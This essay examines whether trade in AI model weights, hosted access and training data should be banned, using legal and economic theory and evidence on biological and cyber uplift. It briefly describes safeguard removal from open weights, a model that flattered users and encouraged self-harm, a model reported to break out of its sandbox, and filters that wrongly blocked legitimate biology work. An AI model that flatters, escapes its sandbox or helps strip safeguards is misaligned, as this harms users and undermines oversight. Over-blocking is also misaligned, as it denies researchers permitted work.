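# Markets in AI Capabilities, Data and Model Weights: Which Goods Should Be Prohibited from Trade

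## What is traded, and what a prohibition can forbid

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers it has learned from data, rather than on instructions a programmer wrote. Companies sell the use of models, supply the learned numbers themselves, and sell the data from which models learn. Most of this trade is ordinary software business. But a model that helps chemists can also help someone make a poison, and medical records can be sold without the involvement of the patients they describe. Some people therefore think the law should ban all trade in certain models and data.

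Some supporters of a ban point to the danger to outsiders. Others believe that certain exchanges are wrong even when both sides want them (economists call these repugnant). Opponents answer that a ban would block useful work and barely hinder a determined buyer. Others would keep the trade but license it, for instance by giving approved users graded and supervised use of a model, an arrangement called structured access. Much of the disagreement depends on which good and which kind of ban people have in mind.

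### The three goods

A software company that wants a chatbot for its customers will usually rent one. It sends the customers' questions to the developer's servers, gets answers back and pays by the amount of text. This is called hosted access, because the model stays on its owner's machines. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, gives Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as examples of models that outsiders can reach only this way.

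A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. A firm that wants to run a model on its own machines, perhaps because its documents are confidential, accepts a licence and downloads the weights. Meta has offered its Llama models this way. Most firms pay nothing, but a firm with more than 700 million monthly users must obtain a separate licence, and Meta publishes a list of uses it forbids to everyone. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with its R1 model and let anyone download it, modify it and use it commercially. Publishing weights for anyone to download, usually free, is called an open-weight release.

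The third trade is in data. A data broker, a firm that gathers records from many sources and resells them, might sell a million patient records to a company building a diagnostic model. Not all data is bought and sold. As Nobel and colleagues describe, anyone can use Common Crawl, an archive of the public web, and researchers can use the picture collection ImageNet for non-commercial work, while many medical and financial datasets never leave the companies that own them. The argument about prohibition concerns sensitive training data, meaning data whose transfer could endanger people or states, or wrong the people it describes.

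Once a deal is done, the three goods have little in common.

| | Hosted access | Model weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one person's use leave less for others? | Yes, a little: every query takes up computing time | No | No, though data that rivals lack may fetch more |
| What does another copy cost? | The customer gets no copy of the model | Next to nothing | Next to nothing |
| Can the seller take it back? | Yes, by closing the account | No | Not reliably |
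| Can anyone trace its later use? | Largely, if the provider keeps records and reads them | Rarely | Rarely, and less still once a model has learned from it |

Hosted access is a service: the customer uses the model but does not receive a copy of it. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that when a political committee used OpenAI's model to build an imitation of the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips that could talk to voters, OpenAI banned the developer's account. They add that such policing requires detailed monitoring of customers, and that it is unclear how much monitoring providers do.

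Weights are more like a secret, which cannot be taken back once it is published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and that model has over 3 million downloads a month. Users of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. They can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and can retrain the model to drop the refusals it learned. Thousands of the open-weight text models in circulation are versions retrained to remove refusals.

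Model weights are hard to recall once they have spread. Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting Llama, but Henderson and Lemley report that it gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

Both comparisons need qualifying. A model that hosting services drop becomes much less accessible to casual users, even if existing copies survive, and Casper and colleagues treat tracing models as an unsolved research problem, so it may yet become possible. Hosted access can transfer some of a model's abilities, much as a locksmith's customer can learn something by watching. A customer can collect the model's answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and Henderson and Lemley think it is fairly easy to do with any model that outsiders can query.

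### What it means to sell weights

A developer who "sells" model weights sends a copy and keeps the original, so the deal is nearly always a licence, which is permission to use the file on stated terms. A licence normally rests on a right that the licensor could otherwise enforce. For ordinary software that right is copyright, but copyright may not cover weights.

Henderson and Lemley argue that American copyright law probably does not protect model weights, for two reasons. First, copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Second, copyright does not extend to procedures, systems or methods of operation, and weights look a lot like one of those. A decent reply is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it, and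 that someone who downloads weights copies the whole file verbatim. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

Datasets have slightly stronger legal protection. The United States has no separate right in databases, and copyright in a compilation covers only a creative selection or arrangement, not the facts it contains. Scraping everything a crawler can reach involves little selection, so a copyright claim on that basis is weak.

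This matters for a prohibition because copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only the people who made it. If a licensee passes the file to a stranger, the developer may have a claim against the licensee but none against the stranger. Even the claim against the licensee is uncertain, because federal copyright law may displace the state contract law it rests on. Henderson and Lemley knew of some account suspensions, but of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. Trade secret law gives a developer some protection, but only until the developer publishes the file.

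So "selling weights" means supplying a copy for payment, together with a promise about its use that a court might not enforce. A statute that prohibited only the transfer of *ownership* of weights would cover almost no such sales. The drafters would have to name supplying a copy as the prohibited act and define payment, which would certainly include money and might also include company shares or a commitment to buy computing time from the supplier.

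The state can, however, ban trade in things whose ownership is doubtful. In *Adjusting Alienability*, a study of legal limits on transfer, Fennell (2009) points out that the things most clearly subject to absolute bans tend to be those whose status as property is questionable. What a developer can forbid depends on ownership, but a legislature can forbid people to hand over a file that nobody owns. If private terms are as weak as Henderson and Lemley believe, any restriction that works on published weights will have to come from legislation. They reach much the same conclusion, preferring that statutes rather than companies' terms separate good uses from bad.

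### Property, liability and inalienability

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) supplied the vocabulary that lawyers still use for rules of this kind. When two people's wishes conflict (one wants to make noise, the other wants silence), the law has to decide which of them prevails. Calabresi and Melamed call what the winner receives an entitlement, and they distinguish three ways the law can protect it.

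Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Hosted access mostly works like this, since a developer can turn a customer away.

Under a liability rule, an outsider may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent, but must pay a price set by a court or agency. Their example is a town that wants a park on land with 1,000 owners. The owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total. The town's 100,000 residents would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in total, so a sale could benefit everyone. But each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and if enough do, the total asking price passes $10 million and the town gets no park. The state can avoid this by fixing the price and compelling the sale. A law that let developers train on any book in return for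 a set fee to the author would also be a liability rule.

An entitlement is inalienable when the state forbids its transfer between a willing buyer and seller, in some circumstances or in all. Most goods are subject to a mixture of rules. For example, a homeowner can refuse to sell to an ordinary buyer, but cannot refuse a government that takes the land for a road and pays for it, and cannot make a binding sale while drunk.

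Calabresi and Melamed give three reasons for a state to forbid a sale between willing parties. The first is harm to others, which economists call an externality. Suppose a landowner wants to sell to a polluter. The neighbours would lose by it, but there are too many of them to organise and pay the owner not to sell. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the damage. But if the damage plainly exceeds anything a polluter would pay, the tax would stop every sale anyway, and banning the sale costs less than measuring the harm. The second reason is the distress people feel when others sell a kidney or sell themselves into slavery, which nobody can price acceptably. The third is to protect sellers from their own bad decisions. Calabresi and Melamed also warn that every such ban makes some group richer, so the official reason may hide a motive to enrich that group. The warning also applies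 to model weights, since a rule against giving them away would benefit companies that rent out hosted access.

In principle, the state could allow trade in weights and use a liability rule to make developers pay for any resulting harm. This currently works badly for open-weight releases in the United States. A developer who publishes weights "as is" can argue that it gave up control and so did not cause what a stranger later did with them, and often nobody can trace the harm to one actor. Nobel and colleagues call it a paradox that the most irreversible kind of release may carry the least legal risk. This is one reason discussions of dangerous weights turn so quickly to bans.

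### Giving, selling and the degrees between

The form of inalienability that matters most here is market-inalienability, the name that the legal scholar Margaret Radin gave, in *Market-Inalienability* (1987), to things that people may not sell but may still pass on in other ways, such as by gift. Human organs are the usual example, and the ban on selling them may be partly meant to encourage donation. Radin's own argument concerns what markets do to our idea of a person, but the category is useful whether or not one accepts that argument. Krawiec (2009) draws a similar line between things that are illegal, things that the state will not let a person part with because they are part of membership in a community, and things that are neither but that the law still keeps out of commerce.

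Such rules are more common than they sound. Porat and Sugarman (2019) list several in *Limited Inalienability Rules*: in many places an accident victim cannot sell the right to sue, nobody can reassign a claim to state benefits, and in most jurisdictions a surrogate mother may accept reimbursement of her costs but not a fee.

Susan Rose-Ackerman divided the idea further in a 1985 article on inalienability. A rule can limit who may hold a thing, what the holder must or must not do with it, and how it may pass to someone else. Rules on transfer can take four forms, because the law can allow or forbid sales and, separately, gifts. Radin's category allows gifts but forbids sales. The reverse also exists. A debtor close to bankruptcy can generally sell a car at a fair price, but runs into legal trouble by giving it to a cousin.

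The rule for kidneys allows gifts but forbids sales. The opposite rule may well be a better fit for dangerous model weights. A sale leaves a named buyer, a contract and often a limited number of copies. A free release leaves none of these, so someone worried about danger has more reason to forbid it than a sale.

Fennell argues that alienability is a matter of degree. Outright bans are fairly rare, and the law more often makes a transfer harder or more expensive by taxing the deal, imposing a waiting period, setting an age limit for buyers, or capping the price. On this view, a ban on sale is a price cap of zero. She also points out that a limit on resale changes who acquires a thing in the first place, since people who only wanted to resell it no longer bother. For example, a broker who cannot sell location records has much less reason to collect them.

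### A ladder of prohibitions

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in other people's software, and plans to post the weights on a public site, free of charge. Five kinds of prohibition might apply, and they cannot be neatly ranked by severity.

A sale ban forbids exchange for money but leaves giving and owning lawful. It would therefore allow this plan, which offers the weights as a free download worldwide, while stopping a rival firm from the more careful step of licensing a similar model to a single bank for a fee, with security conditions in the contract. A defender of the ban could use Fennell's point to argue that fewer firms will train expensive models if they cannot sell them. That is probably true of firms that depend on licence fees, but a company that gives its weights away must already have another reason to pay for training, such as selling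 support or hosting to the people who use them.

A transfer ban forbids handing the good over, whether for payment or for free. Posting model weights online is then an offence, provided that the law counts making a file available for download as handing it over. The ban can stop a release, but once the weights are out it works only against people who repost them. It also forbids transfers that most people would want, such as sending the weights to an outside laboratory for safety tests, so it would need exceptions. In the United States, as Nobel and colleagues note, it might also face a constitutional objection if courts came to regard publishing weights as protected speech.

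Under an export licensing rule, a company needs government permission before a good, or access to it, goes to a foreign person or country. Domestic deals need no permission, but gifts abroad need it just as sales do. People in any country can download a publicly posted file, so if the company must get permission before any foreigner obtains the file, in practice it cannot post the file without permission. If the rule exempts material that is open to everybody, the company can post the file without a licence and needs one only for private dealings with foreign customers.

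A ban on a use leaves training, releasing and downloading a model lawful, but punishes someone who uses it to break into a hospital's network. This kind of ban interferes least with honest users. Much of what it would cover is already a crime, but offenders are hard to catch because no one can monitor open weights centrally the way a provider can monitor its own servers. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in 1985, in a passage Fennell quotes, that restraints on transfer substitute for direct action against misuse where direct action is costly and uncertain. Open weights fit that description very well. But the argument omits the loss to everyone who would have used the thing well, which grows with the share of harmless users.

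The last prohibition is a ban on making or possessing the model. The company may not train it, and anyone who has a copy must delete it. This is no longer a rule about trade. It is the only one of the five that makes it unlawful to keep a copy privately on one's own computer. To enforce that, the state would have to search private computers, possibly a very large number of them if the model was popular.

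The same rules affect the other two goods differently. Every answer from a hosted model uses chips and electricity, so a provider can offer free use only while subscribers, advertisers or investors cover the cost. A ban on charging for hosted access therefore comes close to a ban on offering it. A ban on selling data falls hardest on brokers, whose whole business is resale, and doesn't affect a company that trains its own models on records it collects itself. Unless the ban also covers acquisitions, that company could get a broker's data by buying the broker.

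## The case for prohibition on grounds of danger

Most proposals to ban trade in AI goods rest on the first of Calabresi and Melamed's reasons, harm to people outside the deal. Suppose a developer offers security firms copies of a model that finds and exploits flaws in software. One firm expects to earn $80,000 from its copy, which costs the developer $10,000 to supply. Any price between those figures leaves both better off, by $70,000 in total. But suppose each copy also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching criminals who use it to shut down a region's hospitals, at a cost of $2 billion. The expected loss of $200,000 falls on patients and hospitals outside the deal, so the sale has an expected net loss of $130,000. It goes ahead anyway because neither the firm nor the developer pays for the harm to the hospitals and patients.

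The hospitals can be in danger even if the seller is careful, the buyer is sensible and no money changes hands. If the developer posts the file for free, the danger is at least as great, and probably greater, so the argument supports banning transfers rather than only sales.

An economist would first suggest making somebody pay for the harm instead of banning the sale. A tax of $200,000 a copy would stop this sale but still allow one to a firm that expects to earn $500,000. Letting the hospitals sue the developer would have a similar effect. Both remedies preserve the sales that are worth the risk, which a ban does not, so supporters of a ban have to explain why taxes and lawsuits would fail.

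### When damages and taxes fall short

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply beforehand. Two of the four considerations he named favour rules.

One is that the harm may be larger than the injurer can pay. Take a developer with assets of $2 billion whose model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, and a developer that had to pay in full would spend up to that amount to prevent it. But this developer can lose no more than its $2 billion, so its expected bill is only $20 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on safety. (Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, if any insurer would sell the cover.)

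Injurers may also escape suit. If victims can trace the harm and win in only one case out of four, the expected payment falls again, to $5 million. Courts can correct for this by multiplying damages by four, but that does not work if the company could not pay the original damages.

Dangerous weights meet both conditions. The threat of a claim for damages does not deter a terrorist group, and a developer that has published weights may well escape such a claim.

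Shavell's remaining considerations favour lawsuits. Companies often know more than a regulator about the risks and benefits of their own activity, and AI developers know a lot about their models that outsiders don't. Courts also spend money only when harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to check everybody. Lawsuits are therefore probably the better tool for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice. The case for a ban is strongest when the harm could be big enough to bankrupt whoever caused it.

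A tax avoids some of these problems, since the developer pays before any harm occurs and nobody has to win a case. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains when a limit on quantity does better than a tax. In his model, the government does not know exactly how much an activity is worth to the people who do it, so it cannot be sure how much activity will follow from a given tax. A limit fixes the amount, but the government may have picked the wrong one.

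Suppose the government expects the hundredth buyer of a licensed copy to gain $100,000, and each later buyer to gain $1,000 less than the one before. The hundredth copy also adds $100,000 of expected harm, so 100 is the right number of copies. The government could reach it with a tax of $100,000 a copy or with a cap of 100. If every buyer then gains $20,000 more than expected, sales rise to 120 under the tax but stay at 100 under the cap.

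Which mistake is worse depends on how fast the harm from each extra copy rises. Perhaps the police can monitor a hundred holders but not many more, so that each extra copy adds $4,000 more harm than the last. The ideal number of copies is then 104, and the tax costs society $640,000, compared with $40,000 for the cap. If each extra copy adds only $250 more harm than the last, the ideal number is 116, and the tax costs $10,000, compared with $160,000 for the cap.

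Let *b* be the rate at which the benefit of one more copy falls as the number of copies grows, *d* the rate at which the harm from one more copy rises, and σ² the variance of the government's error in estimating the benefit. If *b* and *d* are constant, the expected advantage of a tax over a limit is σ²(*b* − *d*)/(2*b*²), so a limit is expected to do better whenever *d* is larger than *b*.

Each additional customer for hosted access probably adds about as much danger as the previous one, at least while the provider can monitor its customers. This favours a price, or liability, over a cap. The same reasoning favours a cap when a developer licenses weights to a small group of firms and each new holder makes the group harder to supervise.

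Public release fits Weitzman's smooth curves poorly because it takes the number of holders from a few to everyone in a single step. A tax on release could work in principle if the government set it equal to the expected harm, but nobody can estimate the harm from an unprecedented catastrophe even to within a factor of ten, and a free release brings in no revenue to pay the tax. A tax large enough to matter would stop nearly every release of a dangerous model, so a ban would have the same effect at lower cost, as with Calabresi and Melamed's polluter.

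### What changes when nobody can take the model back

Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake in releasing them lasts longer than a mistake in granting hosted access. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades possible remedies by how close each is to practical use. Models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes got the lowest grade, which means that neither has a working prototype. Limiting release and controlling access got the highest grade.

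A worked example shows how much this matters. The figures are invented, and only the comparison between them is of interest.

Suppose nobody knows at launch whether a new model can help people cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If it can, each year of access adds a 2% chance of such a catastrophe. One year of use reveals whether the model is dangerous. The developer can offer hosted access, which is worth $1 billion a year to society, or release the weights, which are worth $1.5 billion a year because people can adapt the model and run it privately. Either way, the model stays useful for ten years.

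If a hosted model proves dangerous, the developer closes it after the first year. By then, society has gained $1 billion, against an expected loss of $20 billion. Released weights, by contrast, stay in circulation for all ten years. The chance of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the expected loss is about $183 billion.

| | Net result if the model is safe | Net result if it is dangerous | Worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is below |
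|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for ten years | +$10 billion | −$19 billion | 34% |
| Weights released at once | +$15 billion | −$168 billion | 8% |
| Hosted for a year, then released if safe | +$14.5 billion | −$19 billion | 43% |

The last column is the gain in the safe case divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in the dangerous case. For a weight release, that is 15/(15 + 168).

The same thresholds can be stated as overall chances of catastrophe. Hosted access stops being worthwhile when that chance passes about 0.7%, and a weight release when it passes about 1.5%. The limit is higher for a release because its greater benefit can justify more risk. But the same level of suspicion about a model implies nine times as much risk if the weights are released, so a release reaches its limit at a much lower level of suspicion.

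The most useful comparison is probably between releasing the weights now and releasing them after a year. Waiting costs half a billion dollars if the model is safe and saves about $149 billion if it isn't, so waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.3%. Irreversibility on its own supports a delay more clearly than it supports a permanent ban, which needs the further claim that the model is dangerous and will stay so.

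These results assume that the developer notices the danger and acts on it. If it never does, the hosted model runs for ten years like the released one, and hosted access stops being worthwhile at a chance of about 5%, which is lower than the threshold for releasing weights. The same applies if somebody steals the hosted model's weights. The thresholds also depend on the size of the catastrophe, and at $10 trillion they fall to about 5% for hosted access and 0.8% for a release. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if a released model would have helped to find a treatment in time for people who are ill now.

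### Restricting the capability or the misuse

Laws usually deal with dangerous tools, such as kitchen knives, by punishing people who misuse them rather than banning the tools. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gave an early account of when AI calls for something stricter. It divides a misuse into stages: someone acquires the means, uses them, and causes harm by some route, and then others respond. Society can intervene at any of these stages, but Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later ones because more information is available by then. For example, a question about how to break into a network could come from a burglar or from the network's own security staff, and nobody can tell which from the text of the question.

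They accept restrictions on the capability itself under three conditions: later measures are not effective enough, the potential harm is large, and there is a way to restrict misuse without restricting too much legitimate use. Nuclear weapons are their example of the first condition. States try to keep these weapons from spreading because nobody can reliably stop a missile or wants to rely on retaliation.

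In 2021, two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxic molecules and made it reward them instead, which meant swapping a 1 and a 0. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop, it had listed over 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. Anderljung and Hazell support restricting such tools because defending the public against a new poison is hard and punishment comes too late. They would offer the tools as a hosted service with a toxicity filter and let researchers who work on antidotes apply for an exception. They add that controls on the companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter more, because a toxin must be made before it can harm anyone.

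Filtering is less suitable for fraudulent emails written to deceive a particular person, because a model cannot easily tell them from ordinary marketing and a filter would block a lot of legitimate writing. More weight therefore goes to logging suspicious requests and helping recipients' software detect machine-written text.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes an international agreement, modelled on the treaty against biological weapons, not to release the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. This is closer to a general ban on releasing weights, which Anderljung and Hazell did not ask for. The paper compares such weights to a published recipe for a bioweapon, which anyone can exploit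 from then on.

One argument for prohibition depends on who obtains a model's weights. Its proponents think that protecting weights from a rival superpower's spies would take years of extreme effort and drive away many foreign researchers. They consider public release a potentially far greater threat than such theft, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to build a bioweapon. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

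They also argue that whether wide access would help defenders as much as attackers depends on the technology, and that people should share a tool widely if it mainly helps defence. They think attackers have the advantage in biology, because a virus copies itself while scientists are still working on a vaccine. In software, the advantage varies with how often systems are updated. Engineers update a web browser constantly, but a power station may run old programs for decades because it cannot stop for an update or because the company that wrote the software has closed.

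This is a fairly narrow prohibition. For hosted models, Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to detect and refuse malicious requests, but they do not propose closing the service. They are writing about national strategy, and they mostly assert that AI would make such attacks easier. Their main evidence is that some models without safeguards beat experts on written virology tests, which does not show that the models help anyone do the laboratory work.

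### How much the models help

A model adds to the danger only to the extent that it raises someone's chance of causing harm above what search engines, textbooks and other people already make possible. This difference is called uplift.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a real laboratory whether AI models help novices do biology work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use both AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was harmless and carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The staff who judged the results did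 not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, by 68.8% to 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. AI users also got further through nearly every stage of the work, even where they did not finish. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

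This result does not rule out an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

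That range supports opposite conclusions about a ban. Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance each year of a novice causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that uplift in the laboratory carries over directly to attacks. An uplift of 1.4 then adds about $4 billion of expected harm over ten years, and the $15 billion weight release from the earlier example remains worthwhile. An uplift of 2.62 adds about $16 billion, so the release is no longer worthwhile.

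The trial also used models from mid-2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added in the final weeks. Developers have since released several generations of much stronger models. However, the trial made the task easier than it would normally be, because the researchers switched off the filters that screen dangerous questions and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but it provides little evidence about current models or what trained biologists can do with them.

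The main public evidence on current models comes from their developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June report on its tests of the model, placed it at CB-1 and below CB-2. Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

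In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the model the same classification. Anthropic found that the model's ability to replace scarce human experts was still limited by several of the weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1, released earlier that month, below CB-2. It released Opus 5.5 with the stronger biological safeguards it had used for Fable.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 again did not rate the model at CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the card's main results. Teams of specialists used the model on difficult design problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people on the virus problem, 13 said they could not have done the work without the model in the 16 hours allowed. But no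 team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it, and doubts that these tests would give warning of a sudden jump. Earlier in the year, Mowshowitz had objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the company had reworded CB-2, which used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only models that can stand in for world-leading specialists. The change matters to anyone who wants to base a legal ban on such a threshold. What Anthropic believed about Mythos 5 in June sounds a lot like the old definition. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, notes that the company depended on human-intensive tests to judge Mythos 5.1, which makes the judgment hard for others to repeat.

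The novices in the trial got little measurable help from older models, while the latest models save trained people a lot of time on hard biological problems. A supporter of prohibition can reasonably argue that the finding about trained people matters more, because they are the most likely to succeed if they want to do harm. But Anthropic's tests measured help with design, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of models like the latest ones on the scale of Hong and colleagues' trial.

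The evidence on hacking is stronger. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access to selected organisations because it said the model was unusually good at attacking software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, checked this against the public evidence. It combined about fifteen tests into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measure the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one of these, on a network called Cooling Tower, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

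Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The exercise uncovered one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software that moves data across the internet. Still, Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, people would have to repair software much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

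That conclusion supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. Once engineers have repaired a flaw, a model that exploits it poses little threat, and the same model helps them find the next flaw. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Old software in power stations and waterworks is an exception because engineers may never repair it.

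### If most uses are harmless

Nearly everyone who asks a model about viruses is a student, a doctor or a researcher. A ban looks disproportionate because it takes the model away from all of them to stop the handful of people who would misuse it.

One misuse can do more harm than a million ordinary uses do good, so the share of harmless users cannot by itself determine whether a good should be prohibited. Anderljung and Hazell propose multiplying two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The second is the share of misuse that a restriction stops divided by the share of legitimate use that it disrupts. If the product is above 1, the harm prevented exceeds the benefit lost.

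Suppose one in a million uses of a model is a misuse that does $5 million of damage, and the average harmless use is worth $2. Every million uses then produce about $2 million of benefit and $5 million of harm. A ban would prevent both, leaving society about $3 million better off even though 999,999 of those uses were harmless. But a filter that stopped 80% of misuse and blocked 4% of legitimate use would prevent $4 million of harm and block only $80,000 of benefit, leaving society $3.92 million better off. If a decent filter exists, the fact that most uses are harmless is therefore a strong objection to banning a dangerous model outright but a weak objection to restricting it.

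Filters have improved since Anderljung and Hazell wrote. In 2023 an OpenAI image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. But filters still block a lot of legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because so many of the blocks were mistakes. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Help Net Security reports that in early testing of Fable 5.2, biology blocks fell by about a further 40% compared with Fable 5.1, and cybersecurity blocks by about 60%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is right, the blocks it removed hindered researchers without protecting anyone. Fable still refuses most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model.

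A developer can make these corrections only while the model is on its own servers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms: Fable, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available to organisations that apply and pass a check. Nobody can enforce this distinction on a downloaded file. Anderljung and Hazell noted that people could switch off the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, by deleting a few lines of code. For released weights, the filter in the example above does not exist, and the choice really is between allowing everything and allowing nothing.

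### Which goods the argument covers

The argument from danger is strongest for the weights of a model that could substantially help someone kill large numbers of people. The harm could exceed what any developer can pay, victims could not recover their losses in court, nobody could recall the file, and no filter would remain effective after the download. The argument applies equally to sales and gifts. It is weaker for a transfer to one laboratory that keeps the file secure, since the number of holders barely changes. It is also weaker if a similar model is already available from abroad, because a ban then prevents less harm.

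The argument from danger does not cover the weights of ordinary models. A model that translates letters or recommends films may cause harm, but the harm is usually small enough for a court to deal with, and the model adds little to what people could already do. A high score on a written test does not bring a model within the argument unless the model actually increases people's ability to cause harm. Models whose main strength is attacking software are an intermediate case. There is a good case for withholding them until engineers have had time to use them to repair software, but a weaker case for withholding them permanently.

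Danger usually justifies filters, record-keeping and account closures for hosted access. A ban on the service makes sense only where those measures fail badly or where the product has almost no purpose except misuse. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that removed women's clothes in photographs. Society loses very little when a restriction destroys the value of such a product.

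Training data divides in a similar way. Laboratory results showing which mutations make a virus spread faster would have much in common with dangerous weights, because they are easy to copy and nobody can take them back. Selling hospital records can hurt the patients they describe, who are outsiders to the deal, but the harm consists of many separate and mostly modest losses. Few patients would ever learn which broker was responsible, so Shavell's point about escaping suit is a reason to regulate the brokers, but not to ban the sale of records as one might ban the sale of a weapon.

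## The case for prohibition on moral grounds

The argument from danger supports prohibiting a trade only if its harms outweigh its benefits, but some objections to trade do not depend on that comparison. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to a "nudification" app, which makes a fake nude picture of her. He looks at it, deletes it and tells nobody, and she never finds out. She has suffered no loss that a court could measure. Many people would still think that he and the company that sold him the picture wronged her, however much he was willing to pay.

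### Repugnant transactions

Economists usually discuss such objections in terms taken from Alvin Roth's *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007). Roth calls an exchange repugnant if the parties want it and other people think it should not be allowed. In 1998, for example, Californians voted 60% to 40% to ban the sale of horsemeat for people to eat. The ban was unrelated to food safety, and it apparently still allowed shops to sell horsemeat as pet food.

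Repugnance in this sense differs from disgust because repugnant transactions have eager customers, and their opponents often cannot tell that one has happened unless told. By contrast, no restaurant offers a drink made from other people's saliva, and no law has to forbid it, because nobody would order one. This example comes from a conversation about Roth's book *Moral Economics* (2026), published by Thought Economics, that partly paraphrases the book.

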